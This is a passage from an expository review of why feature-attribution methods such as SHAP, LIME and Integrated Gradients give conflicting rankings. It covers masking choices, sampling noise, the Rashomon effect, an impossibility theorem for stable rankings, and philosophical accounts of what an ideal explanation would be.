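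Someone could also exploit this weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier experiments with models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for all realistic inputs. Researchers made that feature's Shapley value vanish by changing the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes that the evidence against masking with unrealistic inputs is compelling.

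The attack is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on marginal masking to detect discrimination. But conditional masking wouldn't tell the auditor whether a model uses race directly, because it can assign importance to race even when the model uses only features that correlate with it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrated this with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. They left body mass index out of the model, but conditional masking still assigned it importance because it correlates with waist circumference and other features. They regard this as a possible advantage, since it can reveal that a model depends on an excluded feature indirectly, through features that correlate with it.

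Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional masking depends on what the explanation is for. Marginal masking is "true to the model", and conditional masking is "true to the data". They tested this argument with two applications.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from a lending website and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their average values in that order and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. For a linear score with weights βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, this result follows almost directly from the formula for the marginal Shapley value:

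score(i) = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This equals the drop in the score when feature i is set to its mean, so the test measures the same quantity that marginal masking computes. It still shows that applicants who want a different decision from this model need that quantity.

The other application was a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues used real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional masking found more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out.

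Using marginal masking with an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features, worked about as well as conditional masking. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So for questions about the data, changing the model can be an alternative to changing the explanation.

Conditional masking also introduces a source of error. The conditional distribution is usually unknown, so a method has to estimate it for each set of features (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Two analysts who both use conditional masking can therefore get different rankings if their estimates differ. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for a global version of conditional Shapley values. Existing software packages had lacked these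 intervals.

Researchers still have no common convention. The same paper reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal masking by default, while the work on tabular foundation models describes conditional Shapley values as standard. Two studies that report "SHAP values" for the same model may therefore have computed different quantities. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and they ask researchers to state which function they used.

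## Changing settings or retraining the model changes the ranking

Two analysts can use the same method with the same masking rule and still get different rankings. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model trained on the German Credit dataset denies Alice a loan. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run on the same model and application ranks savings, checking account and credit history as the top three.

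### Sampling noise

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate their scores from random samples. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that LIME draws new variants of the input every time, so each run fits its linear model to different data. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run kept the top five features, but only three appeared consistently, and their order varied.

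KernelSHAP can be random in two ways. It may sample which combinations of features to mask, and it fills the masked features with values from a background, a limited set of rows from the data. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average over the background. If the background has 100 random rows, that average has a standard error of a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. Features with nearly equal scores can therefore swap places when the background changes.

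More samples reduce this error. Suppose that the estimated gap between two scores is normally distributed around the true gap Δ, with standard deviation s/√n for n samples. The probability that a run puts the two features in the wrong order is then

Φ(−Δ√n / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is a tenth of s, this probability is 16% with 100 samples and 2% with 400. Two independent runs disagree about the pair 27% of the time with 100 samples and 4% of the time with 400. Only features with exactly equal scores would go on swapping forever.

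In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, using breast cancer data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. The order flipped in more than 10% of cases for 47 pairs with 50 background rows and for 18 pairs with 200.

The obstacle is computing time. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows, the number common in SHAP's official tutorials, and one run over 9,000 loan applicants took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Rankings varied between runs even when the model was very confident. A method that chooses more representative background rows made the scores vary less, but the rankings remained about as unstable as with random rows.

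Grad-SHAP draws its baselines at random, so sampling noise may explain part of its low agreement with Deep-SHAP. But Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use no random sampling, and their rankings still hardly agreed on DistilBERT.

### Settings that change the question

Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background with a few weighted cluster centres. This made the explanations more similar across runs, but they could differ sharply from those based on the full training data, because changing the background changes the value function. More computation would make the estimates for the cluster-centre background more precise, but it would not remove this difference.

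LIME has settings of this kind too. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) separates the randomness of sampling from LIME's sensitivity to two settings, the number of samples and how close they are to the input. The number of samples affects only the estimation error, but their closeness defines the neighbourhood that LIME describes.

The colour used to fill masked image patches also changes the ranking. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with six fillings: black, white, red, blue, yellow, and the average colour of the removed patch. They compared the top-ranked patches using the Jaccard index, which for a single patch is 1 if two explanations have the same top patch and 0 otherwise. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the index stayed below 0.7, so different fillings gave different top patches in more than 30% of comparisons.

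Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied such settings in flood detection. They trained a neural network to separate water from background in satellite radar images, using about 450 labelled images from eleven floods. They then altered one patch at a time and scored it by how much the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area the model had marked as water. A negative score means the patch interfered with the prediction.

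They used patches of about 8, 32 and 128 pixels across, either as squares or as irregular pieces that followed the shapes in the image. Larger patches got larger scores, since they change more of the input. A narrow river could also score differently depending on whether the patch followed its course or covered the banks as well. Schlegel and Hänsch then compared five fillings at the middle size:

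| Filling | Replacement for the patch | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The lowest value in the image channel | High positive scores, mostly for background |
| Class mean | The average background value | Signs depend on the scene |
| Local constant | One random value typical of the surroundings | Similar to the class mean, but more varied |
| Substitution | A random patch from another image | Similar to the class mean, with more contrast between water and background |
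| Shuffling | The same pixels in random order | High scores along the water's edge |

In images with wide rivers and large areas of water, filling with the class mean showed water supporting the prediction and the background interfering with it. Shuffling gave the opposite signs for both. Schlegel and Hänsch averaged several draws for each of the three random fillings, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

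Each filling tests a different change. Filling with the class mean turns water into typical background, while shuffling the pixels keeps their brightness but destroys their arrangement. Because water is dark in radar images, filling a patch of land with the minimum value removes the land but also adds something that looks like water.

To check the rankings, Schlegel and Hänsch removed regions from 44 test images in ranked order and tracked the Dice score, which measures how well the prediction overlaps with the true water area. With the minimum as the filling, the score stayed close to 0.8 at first, so the top-ranked regions mattered little to the model. With the class mean, the score fell to about 0.3 after they removed 10% of the regions in images with tiny spots of water, but it fell much more slowly in several other kinds of scene, and no filling was best across all of them.

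The study didn't report rank correlations between the maps. It also grouped the images partly by their class-mean scores, so some of the differences between groups with class-mean filling are unsurprising. The reversal between class-mean filling and shuffling is stronger evidence because it occurs within one group of images.

### Stability depends on the method

Researchers sometimes call a model's explanations stable if they change little during further training. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that such a claim is valid only for the explanation method used to test it.

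They trained three image classifiers to distinguish normal chest X-rays from four kinds of abnormality. For each classifier, they compared heatmaps from epoch 8, before they began to adjust the pretrained layers, with heatmaps from epoch 19. An epoch is one pass through the training data. They made the heatmaps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, and kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three classifiers labelled correctly at both epochs. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two heatmaps and their overlap, which is the area highlighted in both divided by the area highlighted in either.

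| Classifier | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable classifier with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method. In their results, stability also seems to depend on the measure. For both methods, the correlations rank the three classifiers in the reverse order of the overlaps, so ResNet50V2 is the least stable by overlap but the most stable by correlation.

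The classifiers also improved between the two epochs, so a heatmap that changed may accurately reflect a change in the model. Low stability therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation.

### Equally accurate models

Training can also produce different models that are equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use a definition that they credit to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. For a class of models F and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

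R(ε) = all models f in F with average loss on the data of at most ε

The loss measures how badly a model fits. A larger ε admits more models, and if ε is too small the set is empty.

Janzing and colleagues' example of two features that are always equal also shows why models in this set can need different explanations. For any a between 0 and 1, the model

f = a · x₁ + (1 − a) · x₂

makes the same predictions on all real data. If the features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, marginal masking at the point (1, 1) gives Shapley values of a/2 and (1 − a)/2. With a = 0.9 the first feature ranks higher, and with a = 0.1 the second does. Both rankings are right about their own models.

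The models differ only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ are unequal. Marginal masking creates such inputs, while conditional masking avoids them and gives both features ¼ for every value of a. If two models had the same output on every possible input, SHAP with the same masking would explain them identically. Caraker and colleagues report that conditional masking doesn't remove the conflict in general when correlated features have equal causal effects.

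Retraining alone can change many rankings. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data with different random seeds, and 380 of the 435 pairs of features switched order in more than 10% of cases. Sampling noise had caused only 47 pairs to switch that often. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on small datasets, but less on large ones.

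### Different kinds of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) argues that the kind of model, such as trees or linear models, affects explanations more than chance in training does. The study covered 24 datasets and five models: logistic regression, a random forest and three versions of gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). It compared SHAP explanations for cases where all five models predicted the same class.

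Across 93,510 comparisons, Spearman's correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35% of all comparisons. Even the set of top three features differed in 77% of pairs. For defendants in COMPAS whom both models labelled high-risk, XGBoost relied most on prior convictions and logistic regression on age.

In a second experiment, Thackshanaramana trained models on identical data from 20 datasets. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000. Thackshanaramana concludes that chance in training explains none of the gap. But Caraker and colleagues found that the seed has no effect on XGBoost unless it trains on random subsets of the rows or columns. Thackshanaramana used default settings, so the two XGBoost models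 were probably identical, and comparing them can't show how much a random difference in training would matter.

Neural networks don't fit the argument well. Pairs of networks of the same kind had an average correlation of 0.55, only slightly higher than the 0.51 to 0.53 between different kinds of model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this as a limitation and suggests that networks reach different solutions from different starting points.

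Two features of the design may also exaggerate the gap between trees and logistic regression. First, the models agreed only on the predicted class. One could assign it a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99, so the explanations could be accounting for different numbers. Second, the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. When it used LIME for all models on five datasets, the gap in correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the fall to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more alike, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of using two versions of SHAP. The study supports the claim that accurate models of different kinds often need different explanations, but it doesn't establish how much of the disagreement is due to the kind of model.

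### Why one ranking cannot fit every good model

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of features can't have all of three properties if good models order some pair of features differently:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This means a total ranking and has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that sum to the change in the prediction.

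The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that model f gives j a higher score than k, and model f′ gives k a higher score than j.
2. A total ranking must put one of them first. Say that it puts j first.
3. A stable ranking then puts j first for f′ as well.
4. But f′ gives k the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to f′.

If the ranking puts k first, the same argument applies to f.

Correlation matters to this argument only because it makes the first step likely. Suppose that two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping them inside a model then swaps their scores but leaves the model's expected loss unchanged. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, either one is equally likely to get the higher score, so any fixed order of the two is wrong for half the models.

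Caraker and colleagues formalised their theory as 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The only assumption behind the main theorem is the first step. While formalising the theory, they also found and corrected two contradictions in an earlier version of their assumptions.

A checked proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the assumptions may describe real models poorly. According to one of the paper's formulas, when two features have correlation ρ, gradient-boosted trees use the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other. For ρ = 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but in the paper's experiments the ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. The main theorem doesn't rely on this formula.

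### How common the conflict is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how often rankings are unstable. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, using random subsets of rows and columns, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value over up to 500 examples. They considered only pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about its order.

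They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets, or 68%. A dataset counted even if its only unstable pair was two unimportant features, so this figure is not the share of rankings that were unreliable or of datasets where the top feature changed. Datasets with many features also have many more pairs. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

Correlation alone isn't enough to make the order of two features unstable. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never became unstable, because age was about three times as important. The theorem applies only when good models rank a pair of features in different orders.

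### Averages, ties and partial orders

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which averages each feature's importance over many models and reports two features as tied when neither is clearly more important across the models. This makes the ranking more stable, but it may no longer put every feature in order. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

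The number of models needed depends on how far apart the features are. Let Δ be the average gap between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. To keep the probability of a wrong order below 5%, one needs about

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

models. For the two least stable features in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which gives 120 models.

Whether two features are tied can also depend on the number of models, M. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as tied if the average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With Δ/σ = 0.15, the expected gap is 0.75 standard errors for 25 models and 3 for 400, so the same features would probably be tied with 25 models and ordered with 400. A tie may therefore mean only that there were too few models to detect a small difference.

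Laberge and colleagues warn that averaging explanations across models can also hide a good model that disagrees. They simulated data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, had interchangeable effects, a third had a smaller effect, and a fourth had none. They trained five neural networks with similar errors and explained each network's prediction at a point where all four features had the same value. The average SHAP values were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, although neither feature matters more in the true function. x₂ ranked first in four of the networks, and x₁ ranked first in the fifth, which had the second-lowest error.

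Laberge and colleagues instead use a partial order, which ranks one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does. For the five networks, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃, and x₃ ranks above x₄, but x₁ and x₂ are incomparable. They prove that averaging the models' scores or ranks preserves every relation in such a partial order, so the partial order leaves out only the relations on which good models disagree.

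A ranked list with ties can't represent every partial order, because incomparable features aren't the same as tied ones. Suppose one model ranks three features b, a, c and another ranks them a, c, b. Both put a above c, but they disagree about whether b ranks above or below a and c, so b is incomparable with both. Treating incomparable features as tied would make b equal to both a and c, which contradicts the order of a and c.

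The result also depends on which models count as good. Raising ε can only remove relations, because each relation must then hold in more models. Checking every model in the set is also difficult. Laberge and colleagues developed procedures for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but for neural networks they could only train a few models, which may not include ones where a relation fails.

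### Explaining one model or the world

Each model can have a correct explanation even if the explanations differ between models. In the example of the two equal features, each value of *a* gives a different model with its own correct Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the Rashomon set, not a single deployed model. Under their stability requirement, models that work differently must have the same explanation, and someone who wants to understand one model has no reason to accept that requirement.

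In a simulation of loan decisions with 25 models, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on the model. By averaging across models, DASH gave every applicant a stable answer. But if a lender uses only one of these models, the main reason from the average may have played little part in that model's decision. DASH describes what models trained this way tend to use, so it is more helpful to a lender who plans to retrain than to an applicant who wants to know why a particular model rejected them.

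Disagreement between good models is a more serious problem for claims about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reviews 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME and finds that about 42% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. If another model predicts equally well but relies on different features, the first model's explanation isn't enough to establish what customers prefer.

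In the review's simulations, even highly accurate models could have explanations that misrepresented the true relationships. Agreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a better sign than accuracy that the explanations matched the true order of importance. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. Explanations that agree can still be misleading, because models trained on the same biased data can all rely on the same misleading feature. The review therefore recommends using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data and testing those hypotheses by other means.

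## What an ideal explanation would be, and the argument against it

Fixing the model removes the disagreement that comes from retraining, but five methods still gave five different orders for the known function f = x₁ · x₂² + 2.5 · x₃ at the point (3, 1, 1). Whether one of those orders could be the ideal explanation depends on what "ideal" means, and there are at least four possibilities:

- One correct ranking for each prediction. Exactly one order of x₁, x₂ and x₃ would be right, whatever anyone wanted to know.
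- One correct answer once the question is fixed. If someone asks how far the output falls when each feature goes to zero, the answer is 3, 3 and 2.5.
- A full account of how the model works. Here that would be the formula, together with the steps by which the computer evaluates it.
- The explanation that serves a particular user best. Someone who can change only x₃ may just need to know that each unit of it adds 2.5.

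### The argument of Neely and colleagues

Neely and colleagues argue against the assumption that each prediction has one correct ranking. Their argument has five steps:

1. Agreement as evaluation treats a method as better the more closely its rankings match those of an established method.
2. Such a match measures quality only if an ideal ranking exists and the established method comes close to it. Otherwise it shows only that two rankings are similar.
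3. A ranking may capture only a "narrow slice" of the model's behaviour, so many rankings may summarise that behaviour equally faithfully.
4. Many tasks are too complex for people to judge the importance of every word, so many rankings may also be equally plausible.
5. If several good rankings exist, methods that find different ones will agree poorly and look worse than they are.

They conclude that researchers should stop using agreement as evaluation unless they have a ground-truth ranking.

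Neely and colleagues' example for the fourth step is a pair of sentences that contradict each other. If two words indicate the contradiction, which one is more important? With "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed", for instance, removing either "open" or "closed" removes the contradiction, so neither word seems to matter more. They suggest that this kind of difficulty is why collections of human explanations usually record only whether a word is relevant, or let people explain in their own words.

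The example is a good argument against a total ranking, but a ranking that tied "open" with "closed" could still be ideal. The example also concerns what people find plausible, and a trained model might rely far more on one of the two words however uncertain people are. The case against a single faithful ranking therefore depends on the third step, which Neely and colleagues present only as a possibility. A better argument is that gradients, occlusion and Shapley values can all be correct about the same model and still order its features differently.

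Neely and colleagues' methods highlighted different words in the sentence pair "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". They say it is unclear how to tell which explanation is ideal. That is true, but an ideal explanation could exist without anyone being able to identify it. They also don't rule one out in every case, since they planned to construct toy data with a single correct ranking for each input.

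In place of agreement, their 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests of each method, and their 2022 paper suggests that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task at hand, possibly alongside such tests. Checking against intuition measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### How close the methods can be to any ideal

Neely and colleagues say that anyone who judged explanation methods by whether they agree with each other would have to conclude that at most one of the methods they compared was near the ideal. A short calculation shows how near the ideal the methods could be.

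Let A and B be the rankings from two methods and I an ideal total ranking. If A and B order a pair of features differently, one of them must also differ from I on that pair. The number of discordant pairs D therefore behaves like a distance:

D(A, B) ≤ D(A, I) + D(B, I)

Without ties, τ = 1 − 2D/N, where N is the number of pairs. Substituting this gives

τ(A, B) ≥ τ(A, I) + τ(B, I) − 1

The inequality also holds for averages over many texts and methods, so the methods' average correlation with the ideal explanation is at most (1 + their average agreement)/2. This limit is about 0.55 for DistilBERT, where the mean agreement is 0.11, and about 0.71 for the BiLSTM, where it is 0.43. These means leave out the two pairs of closely related methods, but weighting the remaining DistilBERT pairs so that all five methods count equally still gives a limit of 0.55.

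A tau of 0.55 means a method orders about 78% of pairs correctly. If an ideal total ranking exists, the methods must on average get at least 22% of pairs wrong on DistilBERT.

Whether "at most one" method can be near the ideal depends on what counts as near. If two methods each had an average tau of 0.8 with the ideal, their average tau with each other would have to be at least 0.6, and no pair reached that on DistilBERT. If 0.7 is near enough, their average tau with each other only has to be at least 0.4. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP could then both be near the ideal, or DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP could.

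The bound limits the average but doesn't show how the errors are divided between the methods. In the three-feature example, gradient times input gives the order x₂, x₁, x₃ and Integrated Gradients gives x₃, x₂, x₁, so the tau between them is −1/3. If the ideal order is x₂, x₃, x₁, both methods have a tau of 1/3 with it. If the ideal order is the one Integrated Gradients gives, Integrated Gradients has a tau of 1 with it and gradient times input has a tau of −1/3. The average is 1/3 in both cases.

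Low agreement is therefore compatible with one right method and many wrong ones. Suppose that Integrated Gradients always returned the ideal ranking for DistilBERT. The other four methods would then have average correlations of 0.09 to 0.48 with the ideal, and every published figure would stay the same. Neely and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a single ideal, but the correlations alone don't rule out that an ideal exists and most of the methods are bad.

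The bound also fails if the ideal contains ties. If the ideal ranks all the unimportant words in a sentence equally, two methods could order those words in opposite ways without either contradicting it.

### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a more general reason to doubt that a fact has only one explanation. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the question has three parts:

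Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the fact that needs explaining. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts. "Why is this conductor warped?" can mean why this conductor warped and not another one, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. The person asking may want to know the events that led to the warping, or the conditions that made it possible, such as a strong magnetic field.

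A story in the same chapter shows how much the answer can depend on the question. A chevalier explains the length of a shadow on his terrace by the height of his tower. A maid explains the height of the tower by the shadow, which the chevalier had wanted to cover the terrace at every sunset.

*Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies the theory to machine learning. The question becomes why a model gave this output in contrast to the other possible outputs. A change of contrast can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that an image classifier uses two features, fur and ears, which both equal 1 for a particular photograph, and computes these scores:

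Pomeranian = 3 · fur + 2 · ears

husky = 3 · fur

tennis ball = 0

The difference between the scores for "Pomeranian" and "husky" is 2 · ears, so ears get a score of 2 and fur gets 0. The difference between "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball" is 3 · fur + 2 · ears, so fur ranks first. With a baseline of zero, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give these answers.

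For attributions, the relevance relation corresponds to what counts as a contribution, such as the slope at the input or the drop when a feature is missing. Once someone has fixed this and the contrast, the scores follow by calculation. So van Fraassen's theory counts against a ranking that is correct for every question, but it allows one correct answer to each precise question. It doesn't guarantee that every why-question has one. Van Fraassen judges answers by how probable they are, how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and whether a better answer makes them irrelevant. He doubts that combining these criteria into one number would be worthwhile.

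Agreement is more informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. If Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate the same Shapley values, then ranking features by those values is ideal for both. The correlation between the two methods' rankings was only 0.09 on DistilBERT, so their average correlation with the ideal ranking can't exceed 0.55, and at least one method must estimate it poorly.

The main objection to van Fraassen is that he doesn't say which relevance relations are acceptable. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that "anything goes" in his theory unless he restricts them, and that restricting them would force him to accept that explaining well is an objective virtue of a theory, separate from fitting the observations. Van Fraassen rejects this. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter from the same book, he argues that such virtues are reasons to use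 a theory but not reasons to think it true.

The objection applies to attribution too. Alphabetical order gives exactly one correct ranking of the words in a sentence, but it explains nothing about the prediction. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) answers the objection by requiring explanations to cite causal information, while the context determines which information is relevant. It uses an interventionist account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. This requirement excludes alphabetical order, but gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with marginal masking all describe what happens when inputs change, so the requirement doesn't favor one over the others.

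### The whole story about a fixed model

According to *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993), Salmon thought that the work of the philosopher Peter Railton could supply the objective relevance that van Fraassen's theory lacked. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) asks how a short remark can explain an event when it leaves out most of the relevant laws and facts. He answers that the remark gives information about an "ideal explanatory text".

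For an event with causes, this text would describe every cause and every link between causes, the mechanisms involved, and the derivation of the laws that govern them, at all levels of analysis. Railton calls it "the whole story". It could be infinitely long, and he doesn't expect anyone to write it down. He uses it as a standard for judging how much a remark explains, which depends on how well the remark enables someone to answer questions about the text. For example, "the Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" conveys one central fact, while the full text would also cover radioactive decay and how the counter works. Context affects what people choose to say, but not whether it gives correct information about the text.

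Railton's account suggests the strongest defence of a unique truth about a fixed model. A network's computation is finite, and anyone with access can record all its weights and intermediate values. Given the input and a precise definition of the scores, that record determines the gradient, the effect of removing a feature, and the Shapley values, although the Shapley values may take too long to compute. These facts don't contradict one another. In the three-feature example, the slope for x₂ is 6, and removing x₂ lowers the output by 3.

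On this view, rankings can disagree because they summarise different parts of the same truth. Even someone who claims that many rankings are equally faithful assumes there is something for them to be faithful to. A defender of a unique truth can therefore accept all the correlations that Neely and colleagues measured.

However, this defence establishes a full account of the model, not one correct ranking. Five rankings are still possible for the three-feature model, even though the model is completely known. To choose among them by Railton's standard, we would need to measure how much information each one gives about the ideal text. Railton admits that he has no satisfactory theory of this kind of information. His account counts even the remark that the ideal text has more than a hundred words as a minimal explanation.

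The full account may also have no clear boundary. Railton's text includes the history that led to an event, so for a rejected loan it would include the model's training data and the bank's decision to use the model. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) likewise notes that someone who asks about a model's behaviour may also want an explanation of the function the model was meant to learn.

### What serves the user

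A list of millions of weights would explain very little to most people. The philosopher Robert Nozick treats explanation as a relation that either holds or doesn't, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) similarly objects that his account ignores the epistemic side of explanation.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes a correct explanation from a good one. A picture of apes turning into humans is incorrect, because humans share an ancestor with today's apes rather than descending from them, yet it may teach a kindergartner more about evolution than an accurate account would. The paper argues that theories of explanation that consider the audience are better suited to explainable AI than theories that recognise only one true explanation. It also warns that if the only goal were to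 make cancer doctors trust a model, hypnotising them would count as a good explanation. It is sensible to choose among faithful explanations based on a user's needs, but meeting those needs doesn't make an explanation faithful.

Even a true explanation that answers the user's question may omit something important. *Adequate and fair explanations* discusses a loan applicant whose race affected the bank's decision. Telling the applicant that a higher salary would have been enough might resolve their confusion, but it would hide the bias. The paper therefore says the bank must disclose that a white applicant with the same salary would have got the loan.

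Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, call a heatmap a measurement, not an explanation. They define an explanation as a hypothesis, in ordinary language, that predicts the model's output. They tested two such hypotheses about a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using tissue images. One was simply that tumour cells raise the risk score and lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, lower it. The other was a detailed account based on earlier analyses.

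GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used each hypothesis to predict whether 132 image patches would get a high or low score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, both hypotheses scored 0.62. An irrelevant hypothesis about cows and camels scored 0.55. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the simple hypothesis scored 0.77 and the detailed one 0.79.

The result fits the idea that several summaries of a model can be equally good, but the test was too coarse to establish it. Schirris and colleagues suspect that dividing patches into high and low hid the value of the extra detail. When they moved a window across the tissue, they also found errors in the detailed explanation. For example, it implied that healthy glands would lower the score, but including them raised it. So two explanations can predict equally well even if they aren't both faithful.

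### Many useful explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proposes replacing a single explanation with a set of them. Despite the title, the proposal assumes that a ground-truth explanation exists. It also defines faithfulness differently, as matching the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data rather than how a model works.

Li's first theorem concerns an explanation that predicts outcomes almost as well as the true model, with average losses that differ by no more than ε₀. Suppose that in some region of the data its loss exceeds the true model's by at least δ on average. If new data come from the original distribution with probability 1 − λ and from that region with probability λ, the explanation's excess loss is at least

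λδ − ε₀

With δ = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, that is at least 0.04. The theorem shows that a change in the data can expose an error that was too rare to notice. But it assumes that the explanation is wrong somewhere and that a true model exists, so it isn't an argument against an ideal explanation.

The "Rashomon Explanation" set contains every explanation E that meets two conditions:

d(E, E_S) ≤ θ, and E leads to a nearly optimal predictive model

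Here E_S is the ground-truth explanation and d measures the distance from it. If d obeys the same triangle inequality as discordant pairs, two members of the set can be at most 2θ apart. If θ is small, the set contains only slightly different approximations to one ideal, so it can't explain how methods that hardly agree could all be right.

Li also proves that explanations closer to the ground truth give a tighter limit on prediction error. To prove that the set isn't empty, Li needs to assume the converse, that a badly unfaithful explanation can't lead to a nearly optimal model. This assumption can fail when two features are always equal, because an explanation that credits the wrong one predicts just as well.

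To illustrate how explanations vary, Li trained five models on simulated credit scores and explained them with SHAP. For all five, SHAP ranked the number of credit inquiries first and the length of credit history second. For two of them, it reversed the last two features, whose true importances were 25 and 24. This disagreement is much smaller than the one Neely and colleagues found, and it was between models rather than methods.

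Li's method, RashomonLLM, has a language model explain the data as a list of rules, predict outcomes from the rules, and revise them when the predictions are wrong. It repeats this with different prompts and randomly hidden features, then combines the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations. On the simulated credit data, its explanations had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the true importances, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. The comparison covers only four features. SHAP was applied to other models, so its lower score may partly reflect what those models had learned.

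On a dataset of bank customers, RashomonLLM predicted who would leave with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition. Li also tested it on predicting whether users would click on a live stream. Accuracy was 71.1% with uninformative text in place of the explanation, 75.5% with one real explanation, and 77.1% with a summary of fifty, so most of the improvement came from the first explanation. Li acknowledges that the summary, which is itself a single explanation, could also fail if the data changed, but expects that it would take a larger change to expose its errors.

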